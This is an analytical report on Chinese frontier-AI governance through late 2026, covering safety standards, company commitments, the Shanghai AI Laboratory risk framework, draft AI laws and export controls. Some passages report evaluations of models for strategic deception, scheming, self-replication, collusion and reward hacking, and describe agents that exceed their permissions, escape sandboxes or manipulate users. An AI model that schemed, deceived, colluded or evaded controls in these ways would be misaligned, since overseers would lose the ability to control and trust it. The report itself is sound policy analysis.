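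Several recommended texts followed. On 1 July, TC260 issued guidelines for organisations that deploy agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment*, 2026). Four weeks later, it opened a consultation on how agents should identify themselves and communicate securely with one another and with outside tools (MLex, *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard*, 2026).

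### The mandatory standard for agents

The strongest evidence of a shift is an order that the Standardization Administration of China issued on 27 June 2026, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). It started work on 29 mandatory standards, mostly for products such as woodworking machines, farm equipment and electric wheelchairs. The first standard on the list covers the safety of agent applications.

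Mandatory status would be a major change, because companies would lose the legal freedom to depart from the text that they have under GB/T 45654. The agent standard might also cover services that have no influence on public opinion, such as an agent that manages a factory's orders, depending on how the drafters define its scope.

The standard is being drafted. The order sets an 18-month deadline, which falls at the end of December 2027, and requires the responsible bodies to draft the text, consult on it and submit it to technical review. Reuters reported in September that drafting had begun. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, told Reuters that the standard would be the first mandatory national standard of its kind in the world.

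The standard's title refers to agent applications, so the drafters could concentrate on permissions, records and human approval and leave out the underlying model's capabilities. Such rules would still prevent many accidents. A separate standard would then be needed for models that can break through those controls, and China has not announced one.

### What China took, what it changed and who decided

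There is little evidence that China borrowed its system of state testing. The interim measures of July 2023 came before the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, and the criterion for filing was taken from China's own internet regulation. All five entries in the national standard's reference list are Chinese. In the order for the agent standard, the column for naming an international standard to base the text on is blank.

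The state testing therefore resembles frontier testing, but no documents show that its function has changed. If anything was borrowed, it was most likely the 2024 passage on deception, self-copying and weapons, which covers the same dangers as foreign texts of the time. TC260 named no source for the passage, which does not appear in the later national standard.

Watson's theory fits this case poorly, because Chinese drafters wrote their own rules instead of copying. But they had few respected standards to copy in early 2024, since ISO/IEC 42001 contains no test of a model's output, and Tse's remark suggests they have none for agents now. Haley's emphasis on institutions fits better. Companies follow a voluntary standard closely because the CAC can delay their products.

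TC260 wrote the tests with the companies that have to pass them. About forty organisations drafted the 2025 standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax, universities and police researchers. The order for the agent standard lists only three drafters: the state-owned operator China Mobile, the electronics standards institute CESI and CNCERT. More may join, but no leading private developer is listed yet. The CAC, listed in the order under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, is responsible for the project.

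## Frontier safety commitments by Chinese companies

Chinese regulators mainly test what a chatbot writes, so protection against models that could plan a cyberattack or help someone make a weapon still depends largely on their developers. In May 2024 the Chinese developer Zhipu promised in Seoul to set limits for such risks and to hold back any model that exceeded them. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, signed a domestic text that covers many of the same subjects but has no such limits.

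### The promises made in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments require each company to write a frontier safety framework, which works in four steps:

1. The company assesses a model's risks at every stage of its life, from development to use.
2. It sets thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them.
3. It explains which safeguards would keep the model's risks below the thresholds.
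4. If no safeguards can do that, it does not develop or deploy the model.

A company might, for example, set a threshold at the point where a model substantially helps someone without scientific training make a biological weapon. Setting the threshold in advance is important because a company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable.

Each signatory chooses its own thresholds, so two companies could draw different conclusions from the same test. Tech Monitor reported that the companies had not agreed on a common definition but had promised to take input from outsiders such as governments. They also promised to keep investing in their ability to evaluate models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The law firm Freshfields notes that signatories were to release details of their thresholds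 before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI later joined Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, in making frontier safety commitments. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not done so by early 2025.

### The Alliance's version

All six of these companies signed the domestic text, the AI Safety Commitments of 24 December 2024, which the AI Industry Alliance of China launched. The Alliance is a trade body and a close partner of the industry ministry's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

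The signatories made six pledges. The table compares them with the Seoul text and relies on Concordia's English summary for the Chinese side.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Alliance commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company defines the severe risks it would find intolerable | None; companies set up processes to identify and reduce risks throughout development |
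| Holding back a model | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | No such promise |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Rigorous safety and security tests, such as red-teaming |
| Transparency | Publish the safety framework and report on how the company applies it | Greater transparency, without a promise to publish a framework |
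| Outside scrutiny | Take outside input on thresholds and explain the part outsiders play | Make external oversight possible |
| Staff and resources | Internal accountability, with enough resources for it | Dedicated safety teams |
| Security and research | Protect unreleased models from theft; study the risks AI poses to society | Protect data, software and hardware; study frontier safety, especially for agents and robots |

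The Chinese commitments cover similar subjects to those made in Seoul, and foreign observers have stressed the similarities. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the Chinese commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones, and Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, describes Chinese and Western companies as converging. But Concordia also points out that the Seoul text places more emphasis on critical thresholds, which are the part most likely to cost a company money.

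The Seoul commitments and the Alliance's text both call on developers to test for and reduce dangers such as a model's ability to break into a power grid's control systems. If the safeguards do not work, a Seoul signatory has promised to stop, while a company that signed only the Alliance's text can release the model and still claim to have kept its pledges.

The Chinese scheme has one advantage in that CAICT follows up on the commitments, whereas the Seoul text gave nobody this task. CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as the structure of their safety teams and the data they use in safety tests, and it planned to collect good examples for the rest of the industry. DeepSeek and other companies reportedly disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the commitments.

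CAICT's request is also the best evidence of borrowing from American companies. In encouraging companies to share their methods for evaluating risks, CAICT referred to the frontier safety frameworks of two American companies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. CAICT officials therefore knew how American companies used thresholds, even though the pledges include none.

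### Yellow lines and red lines

Thresholds did enter Chinese practice in 2025, through a research laboratory. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which has two thresholds for each risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a danger that the framework treats as intolerable. They divide models into three zones:

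- **Green:** the developer can release the model in the normal way and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer needs stronger safeguards and must control who can use the model and how.
- **Red:** the developer suspends development, deployment or both.

The red zone has much the same consequence as the fourth step of the Seoul commitments. The yellow zone adds an intermediate stage between an ordinary release and no release.

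To place a model, assessors examine three things, which the framework calls E-T-C. The deployment *environment* is where the model operates and what it can reach. The *threat source* is who or what might cause harm, such as a criminal or the model itself. The *enabling capability* is what the model must be able to do for the harm to occur.

The same model can thus pose different risks in different settings. If a model is good at finding software flaws but runs on an isolated computer used by a few trusted engineers, an outside attacker cannot reach it. If the company then connects the model to the internet and opens it to the public, the environment and the likely threat sources change but the capability stays the same, so a test score alone would not reflect the difference in risk.

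*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2025), a Shanghai AI Laboratory report, applies the method to recent frontier models. It covers seven risk areas and reports that no model crossed a red line.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI that carries out AI research without human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
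| Self-replication | Most models green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming (hiding aims from people) | Most models green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow, because they influenced people effectively |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow could not be ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI systems | No model crossed the red line |

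The biological and chemical result is the hardest to act on. Chen and colleagues wanted more detailed study of how an attack might happen before making stronger claims. A company that cautiously treated the uncertain cases as yellow would have to control how most of these models were used, which it can no longer do for a model whose weights are already public.

The cyber result is probably the most outdated. By August 2026 a Chinese developer considered its own model's hacking ability serious enough to delay publication. The same month, Concordia reported from a separate monitoring project that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These projects used different tests, so their results do not show which models would now cross the yellow line for cyberattacks.

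Shanghai AI Laboratory also has no evident power to apply its lines to other developers. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, found little public evidence that it can demand access to competitors' models before release or that its results affect regulatory approval. He adds that the laboratory develops frontier models itself, so it could end up judging its rivals. His account appears in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

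### Company practice in 2026

Reviews in 2025 found that no leading Chinese developer had published a frontier safety framework, so Zhipu appears to have missed the deadline for doing so that it had accepted in Seoul. It is unclear whether any of these companies had published one by November 2026.

In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the intended task. Such work may make products safer, but outsiders cannot learn from it which test result would stop a release.

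Two companies disclosed tests of a dangerous capability in the second half of 2026, and both tests concerned cyberattacks.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed publishing its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia researcher said that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

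Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German article, reproduces scores from the company's own documentation. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, the score rose from 77.2 for the previous version to 84.5, slightly above the scores of two leading American models. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 but stayed below those of the American models.

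Z.ai wrote that these abilities had developed faster than it expected, though Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities.

**Kimi K3.1 Pro.** Before introducing this model on 24 October 2026, Beijing-based Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and from the simulated tasks it practised on. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal cyber test, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without these precautions. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody has independently verified the results and that the new model still outperformed its predecessor.

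The two releases come closer to the Seoul commitments than the Alliance's pledges do, because each company changed a product in response to a specific danger. But Z.ai announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing, which suggests it was deciding when to publish the weights, not whether to.

Moonshot came nearer to stating a threshold, saying it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit depends on what other models can already do, so it will rise whenever a competitor releases a stronger one. A Seoul threshold is supposed to depend on how much harm the company considers intolerable, regardless of how careful its competitors are.

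Most evidence about safeguards in other Chinese models is less encouraging. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models in late 2025 and found that most lacked sufficient protection against use in cyberattacks.

### Open weights and imported safety rules

A frontier safety framework assumes the developer remains in control of its model after release. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights cannot do any of this to copies other people already have.

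Z.ai described three layers of protection for GLM-5.3: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training that teaches the model to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring apply when people use the model through Z.ai's own service, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. The downloaded copy includes the refusal training, but users can alter it. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

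Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the debate, later reported that GLM-5.3's safeguards could easily be weakened. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests.

Moonshot's method suits open weights better, because an attacker has less to unlock in a model that never learned a skill. But someone with enough computing power could train the missing skill back in, and the 9.5-point drop left most of the measured ability in place. Filtering may also remove knowledge that defenders need.

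A company that releases open-weight models can still adopt a Seoul-style framework. Meta and Mistral AI, which had both released such models, signed the commitments alongside Zhipu. But the company would have to apply its threshold before publishing the weights, and its testers would have to remove the model's refusals before examining it. A two-week trial with trusted partners can reveal dangers while the company can still withhold the weights, but it offers no protection afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work.

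Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep their model weights open. Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the conference report, found that chatbots and similar text services earn little in China, so the companies depend increasingly on customers abroad. Company leaders told him that the government was not pressing them to close their models. At the conference, President Xi Jinping presented openness as central to China's AI strategy, which makes a general ban on open weights unlikely. The export controls that two ministries proposed in October 2026 would instead add a licensing step for the most capable models.

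In July 2025, CAICT tried to address the risks through another voluntary text, an initiative on the safety of open-source models launched with Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and a United Nations agency. Its four principles are safety standards, secure infrastructure, responsible use and international cooperation (City News Service, 2025). None of them specifies when a company should keep its model weights private.

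### The agent convention of November 2026

The newest commitments are in a self-discipline convention on AI agents, which CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi and Ant Group, issued at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November 2026.

The security measure is the closest of its eight measures to frontier safety. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), it calls for risk assessment, monitoring of agents as they run, controls on their behaviour and circuit breakers that stop them when something goes wrong. The aim is to prevent agents from exceeding their permissions, leaking private data or getting out of control. Users should also have the final say on important matters, and companies should guard against agents that flatter or manipulate people.

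The promise of a circuit breaker is more concrete than the Alliance's general commitment to reduce risks. If an agent that manages a company's payments starts opening new accounts, software can cut off its access before anyone understands why it is doing so. But the published accounts of the convention mention no capability threshold and no promise to withhold an agent from the market. Several of the eight measures, such as connecting different companies' agents and spreading their use across the economy, serve industrial policy.

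The convention originated domestically. IT之家's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》* reports that CAICT described it as a way to strengthen industry self-discipline, a task set out in the government's May 2026 agent policy. The founders promised to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. It is unclear what would happen to a company that broke the convention.

### Why practice falls short of the pledges

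Graylin attributes the gap partly to how companies think about safety. He found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, and seldom as a research priority of their own. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Loss of human control was largely absent from the companies' priorities.

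His evidence comes from conversations in July 2026, mostly with people he does not name. Triolo saw a safety community maturing quickly, but he was describing research institutes more than companies, so both men may be right. Z.ai's delay in August and Moonshot's filtering in October also show that at least two companies were willing to do something no published rule required.

The companies may still have been anticipating new rules. Moonshot announced its precautions eight days after the ministries proposed banning exports of AI with powerful hacking abilities. The proposal is unlikely to have prompted the decision to filter training data, because filtering has to happen before a model is trained. Earlier warnings could have, since news reports in July described meetings where officials discussed such restrictions with large technology companies.

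Several people told Graylin that American limits on chip exports make Chinese AI less safe, because companies short of computing power use less of it for testing. This is plausible for large evaluations, in which a model may attempt the same long task hundreds of times. But the people making the argument also want the limits lifted, and Graylin gives no figures for what any company spends on tests. A shortage of chips cannot explain the lack of published thresholds, since writing a policy takes almost no computing power.

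The lack of a legal requirement explains more. The filing procedure does not require a company to submit a frontier safety framework, and no Chinese regulator publicly checks whether signatories keep their promises. Companies devote staff and money to the tests of political content that can delay a product. California law requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

Law is only part of the explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before any statute required them. Founders and staff at both companies were already worried about catastrophic risks, and the companies faced pressure from researchers and the press. A legal duty might therefore matter more in China, where fewer people inside the leading companies seem to be pressing for such a framework. A quick change in companies' behaviour after regulators introduced the duty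 would make this easier to judge.

### What was taken, what changed and who decided

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments unchanged, but there is no clear evidence that it carried out the central promise. The Alliance's text is best classed as an adaptation. It covers testing, transparency and safety research, but leaves out the thresholds and the promise to hold back a dangerous model. The documented link to foreign practice is CAICT's follow-up request, so the Alliance may have reached some of the same ideas independently.

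The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia includes the parts that the Alliance omitted and adds the yellow line. It is the closest Chinese counterpart to the policies that companies promised in Seoul, but neither organization can require companies to follow it. This may change, because the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety.

Merry's theory predicts that intermediaries will change how a foreign idea is presented but keep its core. The researchers in Shanghai and Beijing did both, but CAICT, which works for a ministry and with the companies concerned, left the core out of its text. DiMaggio and Powell's account of imitation fits CAICT's use of American frameworks as models. Meyer and Rowan's warning about structures adopted for show may also apply, because outsiders cannot see how most signatories decide whether to release a model.

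Companies made the most important decisions in 2026. Z.ai set the length of its delay, and Moonshot chose what to filter. CAICT organised the domestic pledges and the agent convention, in line with government policy, but developers still decided whether to publish their models' weights.

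## Foreign legal models in China's draft AI laws and export controls

No Chinese statute requires developers to set safety thresholds or hold back a dangerous model. A general AI law could do so, and since 2023 Chinese scholars have drafted versions that resemble the EU's AI Act in several respects. In October 2026, a numerical threshold found in American frontier AI laws also appeared in a Chinese draft list of technologies that need permission for export.

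### The Model AI Law and its rival

A group led by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published the first version of its Model AI Law in August 2023 and version 2.0 in April 2024. The text has no official status. The privacy association IAPP compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and found their approaches similar. Both sort AI by risk and place extra duties on developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built.

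The Model Law sorts AI activities more simply than the EU does. Those on a "negative list" would need permission in advance, while all others would only have to be registered. For example, the EU treats credit scoring as high-risk, so a company selling software that scores loan applicants must check that it meets requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, but does not need a permit. If credit scoring were on the Model Law's negative list, the company would have similar duties and would also need permission. The negative list has a domestic precedent, since China already used such lists to control foreign investment.

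Developers of foundation models would have to manage risks, improve their data and help the companies that build on their models meet their own obligations, much as in the EU. They would also have to accept outside supervision and publish social responsibility reports, both of which China's Personal Information Protection Law already requires of large internet platforms.

The Model Law is more generous to industry than the EU's Act in two ways:

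- **Open source.** The EU waives some duties for open-source models, but not for those that pose systemic risk. The Model Law would exempt free and transparent open-source AI from legal liability, and reduce or waive liability for providers that could show they had followed a national compliance system. It also proposes tax incentives, an open-source foundation and government purchases of open-source products.
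- **Copyright.** The EU lets rights holders reserve their works from use in training. The Model Law proposes a statutory licence, under which the law itself permits the use and settles how to share the revenue. Providers would not be liable for infringing output if they labelled it, handled complaints and acted on violations.

In 2024, a group centred on the China University of Political Science and Law published a rival to the Model Law, the Artificial Intelligence Law (Scholars' Suggestion Draft). *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, describes the Model Law as centralised and precautionary, and the rival draft as more flexible, tiered and meant to encourage innovation. The rival draft reserves its heaviest duties for "critical" AI, such as systems that run essential infrastructure. This also resembles the EU AI Act, whose high-risk category includes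 safety components of critical infrastructure.

The clearest sign of European influence is the definition of AI. Wang and colleagues adopt one that closely follows the EU AI Act and report that it is widely accepted in China, including in the two drafts. But the EU took its definition from the OECD with slight changes, so the Chinese drafters may have used either source.

### On and off the legislative agenda

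In its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, the State Council listed an AI law among the bills it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. It dropped the bill from its 2025 plan and promised only to advance legislation for the healthy development of AI. In October 2025 the Standing Committee instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for ethical rules and closer monitoring of risks, but it contains no detailed duties for frontier developers.

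Both groups of scholars continued their work, and in early 2026 they paid more attention to extreme risks. The Academy's group published ten proposed changes for version 4.0 of the Model Law. One would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or by failures that spread from one system to another. Another would extend these duties to AI agents. The university group called for frontier safety standards, early warnings, emergency procedures and rules on who is responsible for extreme risks.

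According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the two groups increasingly overlap in membership and content. This makes an agreed proposal more likely, though according to the newsletter, it was unclear whether or when a general law would follow. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October 2026 again covered expert draft laws.

Other Chinese scholars also draw ideas from European law. In *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance*, Sun and Yusufu (2026) suggest drawing on the EU's AI Act to introduce compulsory liability insurance for high-risk AI systems. The Act has a high-risk category but does not require such insurance, so this would be a new duty. They also want negative lists to set firm limits in areas such as criminal justice and social security. They call the EU's data protection rules a valuable reference but warn that their strictness could hold back innovation.

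On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, said it was speeding up legislation on AI. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese news report, the rules would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, with safety standards for the whole life of a system. Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

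Wang also offered companies transition periods, guidance and regulatory trials in particular industries, where they could test products and correct mistakes. Officials would review the rules regularly and change those that no longer worked. The government could do all this through a single AI law or through several laws and standards. The report mentions neither a bill nor a date.

### Why no general law has passed

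The State Council has not publicly explained in detail why it dropped the bill. One likely reason is that regulators can already deal with many problems without it. Wang and colleagues report that by August 2024 providers had registered 2,579 algorithms and generative AI services under three sets of rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Legislators were also considering AI clauses for laws on subjects such as finance and road traffic.

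This piecemeal approach suits a government that wants to experiment. For self-driving cars, officials started with local trials and turned the results into national rules. Wang and colleagues recommend the same gradual method for AI as a whole, because a comprehensive statute could soon be out of date. But the piecemeal approach leaves a gap in frontier safety, since rules for cars or banks do not cover a model that nobody uses yet.

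A general law would also have to decide which agency is in charge. The Model Law proposes central control, whereas the CAC, the industry ministry, the planning commission and other agencies now share responsibility for AI policy. Disagreement among them could help explain the delay, but their discussions are not public. Economic priorities probably mattered too. Both drafts include commitments to support innovation, and Wang's offer of transition periods suggests that the government still worries about the cost of compliance.

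### The export-control draft of October 2026

The export proposal advanced much faster. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a plan to add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. China has kept the catalogue since 2001, and added algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

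The list is not final. The Ministry of Commerce invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026), and the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) still described the list as a draft on 17 November. However, its registration requirement has applied since 16 October. Companies must register with the ministry before exporting any listed technology, even under a deal that was already in progress. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control.

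The draft would prohibit the export of six AI technologies and restrict the export of seventeen. The prohibited group includes models trained on "core data", which the state considers most sensitive for national security, and advanced agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. It also includes AI with strong hacking abilities. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reports that this entry covers systems with high success rates in writing malicious code, escaping sandboxes and copying themselves. Frontier safety researchers also test for these dangers.

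The draft sets unusually precise limits for agents. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), in the magazine 南风窗, one criterion is the ability to break a job into at least 20 steps, with 80 percent accuracy in planning and 90 percent success in execution. Another is the ability to coordinate at least 60 agents at once while meeting set limits on time and consistency.

The entry for large models restricts their "core technology". This means a model's weights and important intermediate versions, its source code and design, and methods for training it or running it efficiently. A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three criteria:

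1. Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It is among the world's top ten in public evaluations.

Press reports have disagreed about how these criteria combine. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that a model must have 2 trillion parameters and also be trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data, unless it ranks in the top ten. The law firm reads the three criteria for core technology as alternatives and training on important data as a separate entry, which explains the confusion. That entry has its own exceptions, including one for cases where important data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the total and the developer meets further safety conditions. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), Colville and 南风窗 also read the three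 criteria as alternatives.

The top-ten criterion is the vaguest. The ranking may concern overall performance, a specialised skill, volume of use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not specify whose ranking counts, although rankings often differ. A model could need an export licence because it is one of the ten safest in the world, which is hard to reconcile with a safety purpose.

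### Calculating training compute

Developers rarely publish the number of operations they used, but outsiders can estimate it with a formula that OpenAI researchers popularised in 2020:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

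The estimate leaves out some calculations, such as the extra ones needed for very long texts. A developer must also know which stages of training count. California's law, for example, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a figure for the first training run alone may be too low.

Many Chinese developers use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token. Take a model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data:

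6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

This is about one eleventh of the 10²⁶ threshold. It is also just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

In a dense model, every parameter works on every token. A dense model with 2 trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after this many tokens:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹²

A model with 2 trillion parameters would cross the threshold at about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the data in the first example. It would need a Chinese export licence even below that threshold, because of its parameter count.

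The parameter criterion matters more in China. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses only 50 billion of them at a time would fall under the draft despite its modest training compute. According to estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October 2026, and the largest had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵. Four had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The largest Chinese models may therefore be above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but far below the American states' threshold.

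Parameters are easy to count, but a company could avoid the rule by designing its next model with 1.9 trillion. However, Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so some companies seem unlikely to limit the size of their models to make exports easier.

### A licence instead of a safety duty

The same amount of computing has different legal consequences in different places:

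| Rule | Threshold in operations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes systemic risk, and the provider must evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
| American AI diffusion rule of January 2025, withdrawn in May 2025 | 10²⁶ | Exporters needed a licence for the weights of certain closed models |
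| Chinese draft of October 2026 | 10²⁶, or either of the other two criteria | Exporters need a licence for the model's core technology |

In California, a large developer that crosses the threshold has these duties wherever its customers are. Under the Chinese draft, a company could train the same model and offer it throughout China without any new safety duty. The licence requirement would apply only when the company sent the technology abroad, and would depend on how it did so.

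Suppose a company in Hangzhou has finished a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and has not yet released it. The ministry's answers to reporters, which IT之家 reprinted, would lead to these results once the list is final:

- **Online access.** Foreign customers use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The company needs no licence, because the technology stays in China.
- **Its own servers abroad.** The company installs the model on a foreign cloud that it owns. This counts as an export, but it may qualify for an automatic licence.
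- **Open release.** The company publishes the weights. This also qualifies for an automatic licence. Once the weights are public, the controls no longer apply to them.
- **Delivery to a foreign customer.** The company hands over the weights under a contract. It needs an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse.

Lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device would be exempt too. But a foreign takeover of the company would require a licence, according to ChinaTalk, which links this part of the draft to Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Manus had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. In April 2026, the planning commission used its power to review foreign investment and ordered the parties to cancel the deal. The new list would give officials a second way to stop such a sale, even after a company had moved abroad.

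The ministry says automatic licences will let companies export almost as soon as they report. Colville points out that no procedure yet exists for issuing such licences for technology. China has issued them for imported goods since 2004, usually after ten working days. A similar wait would hardly affect most releases.

The interim registration has not stopped open releases either. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in the commentary *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing.

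### Whether China borrowed the figure

The figure of 10²⁶ first became prominent in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report to the American government on models above that threshold. It then appeared in the diffusion rule and in the state laws. No available Chinese document names any of these as the source.

The Ministry of Commerce said that China had consulted "common international practice". ChinaTalk mentions this remark in its discussion of the threshold, but the ministry was explaining why it controls exports of AI, solar and biomedical technology at all. It had just said that all major economies have such controls. The remark is good evidence that officials looked at foreign export controls, but weak evidence about the threshold.

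Officials probably borrowed the 10²⁶ figure from the American precedent. If they had based it on Chinese models, they would probably have set it lower, since the largest had reached only a fifth of it. Chinese commentators also knew the precedent well. Yuyuan Tantian criticises the diffusion rule for treating countries differently according to how sensitive Washington considered them, and contrasts it with China's list, which applies to every destination. Still, 10²⁶ is a round number, and officials may have chosen it with the next generation of models in mind.

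If the threshold in the Chinese draft was copied, whether its function changed depends on the source. In the state laws the threshold triggers safety duties, whereas in the Chinese draft it triggers an export licence requirement. The diffusion rule used the threshold for much the same purpose as the Chinese draft, and it also did not restrict published weights.

### The safety rationale and its critics

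The Ministry of Commerce gives safety as the first reason for the AI entries. Its spokesperson said criminals or hostile groups could use the listed hacking technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. According to Xinhua, the aim is to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control at all times. The ministry's second reason is to encourage open source and international cooperation, and it offers easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

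Critics see other motives. ChinaTalk says that in recent years the catalogue has listed technologies that give China leverage over other countries, but it classes the controls on frontier models and chip design mainly as intellectual property protection. Taiwan's United Daily News presents the list as a counter-attack against American limits on chip exports (*陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*). Colville thinks officials currently want to monitor open-source releases more than obstruct them, but warns that they could later use the licences to delay or block a release. The ministry denies that it is targeting any country.

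The safety argument is convincing for the hacking entries. An outright ban on exporting software that writes malicious code and copies itself would keep some dangerous tools from foreign buyers, though it would do nothing about misuse inside China. The argument is much weaker for the three criteria on large models. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model online, so the licence would not stop them from asking it for help with an attack. Open release, which gives up control over a model's safeguards, would get an automatic licence, while a sale to one identified customer would need a full review. That difference makes sense as a way to keep valuable technology from a foreign competitor, but little sense as a way to contain a dangerous model.

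The draft might even reduce safety for a while. ChinaTalk notes that companies have an incentive to release large models before the list becomes final, because the controls would not cover technology that is already public. Developers who rush to release a model may spend less time testing it.

The ministry could answer this criticism by attaching safety conditions to automatic licences, such as proof that the developer had tested an open model for dangerous capabilities after removing its refusals. Officials could then block the release of a model that failed. Neither the announcement nor the ministry's answers contain such a proposal.

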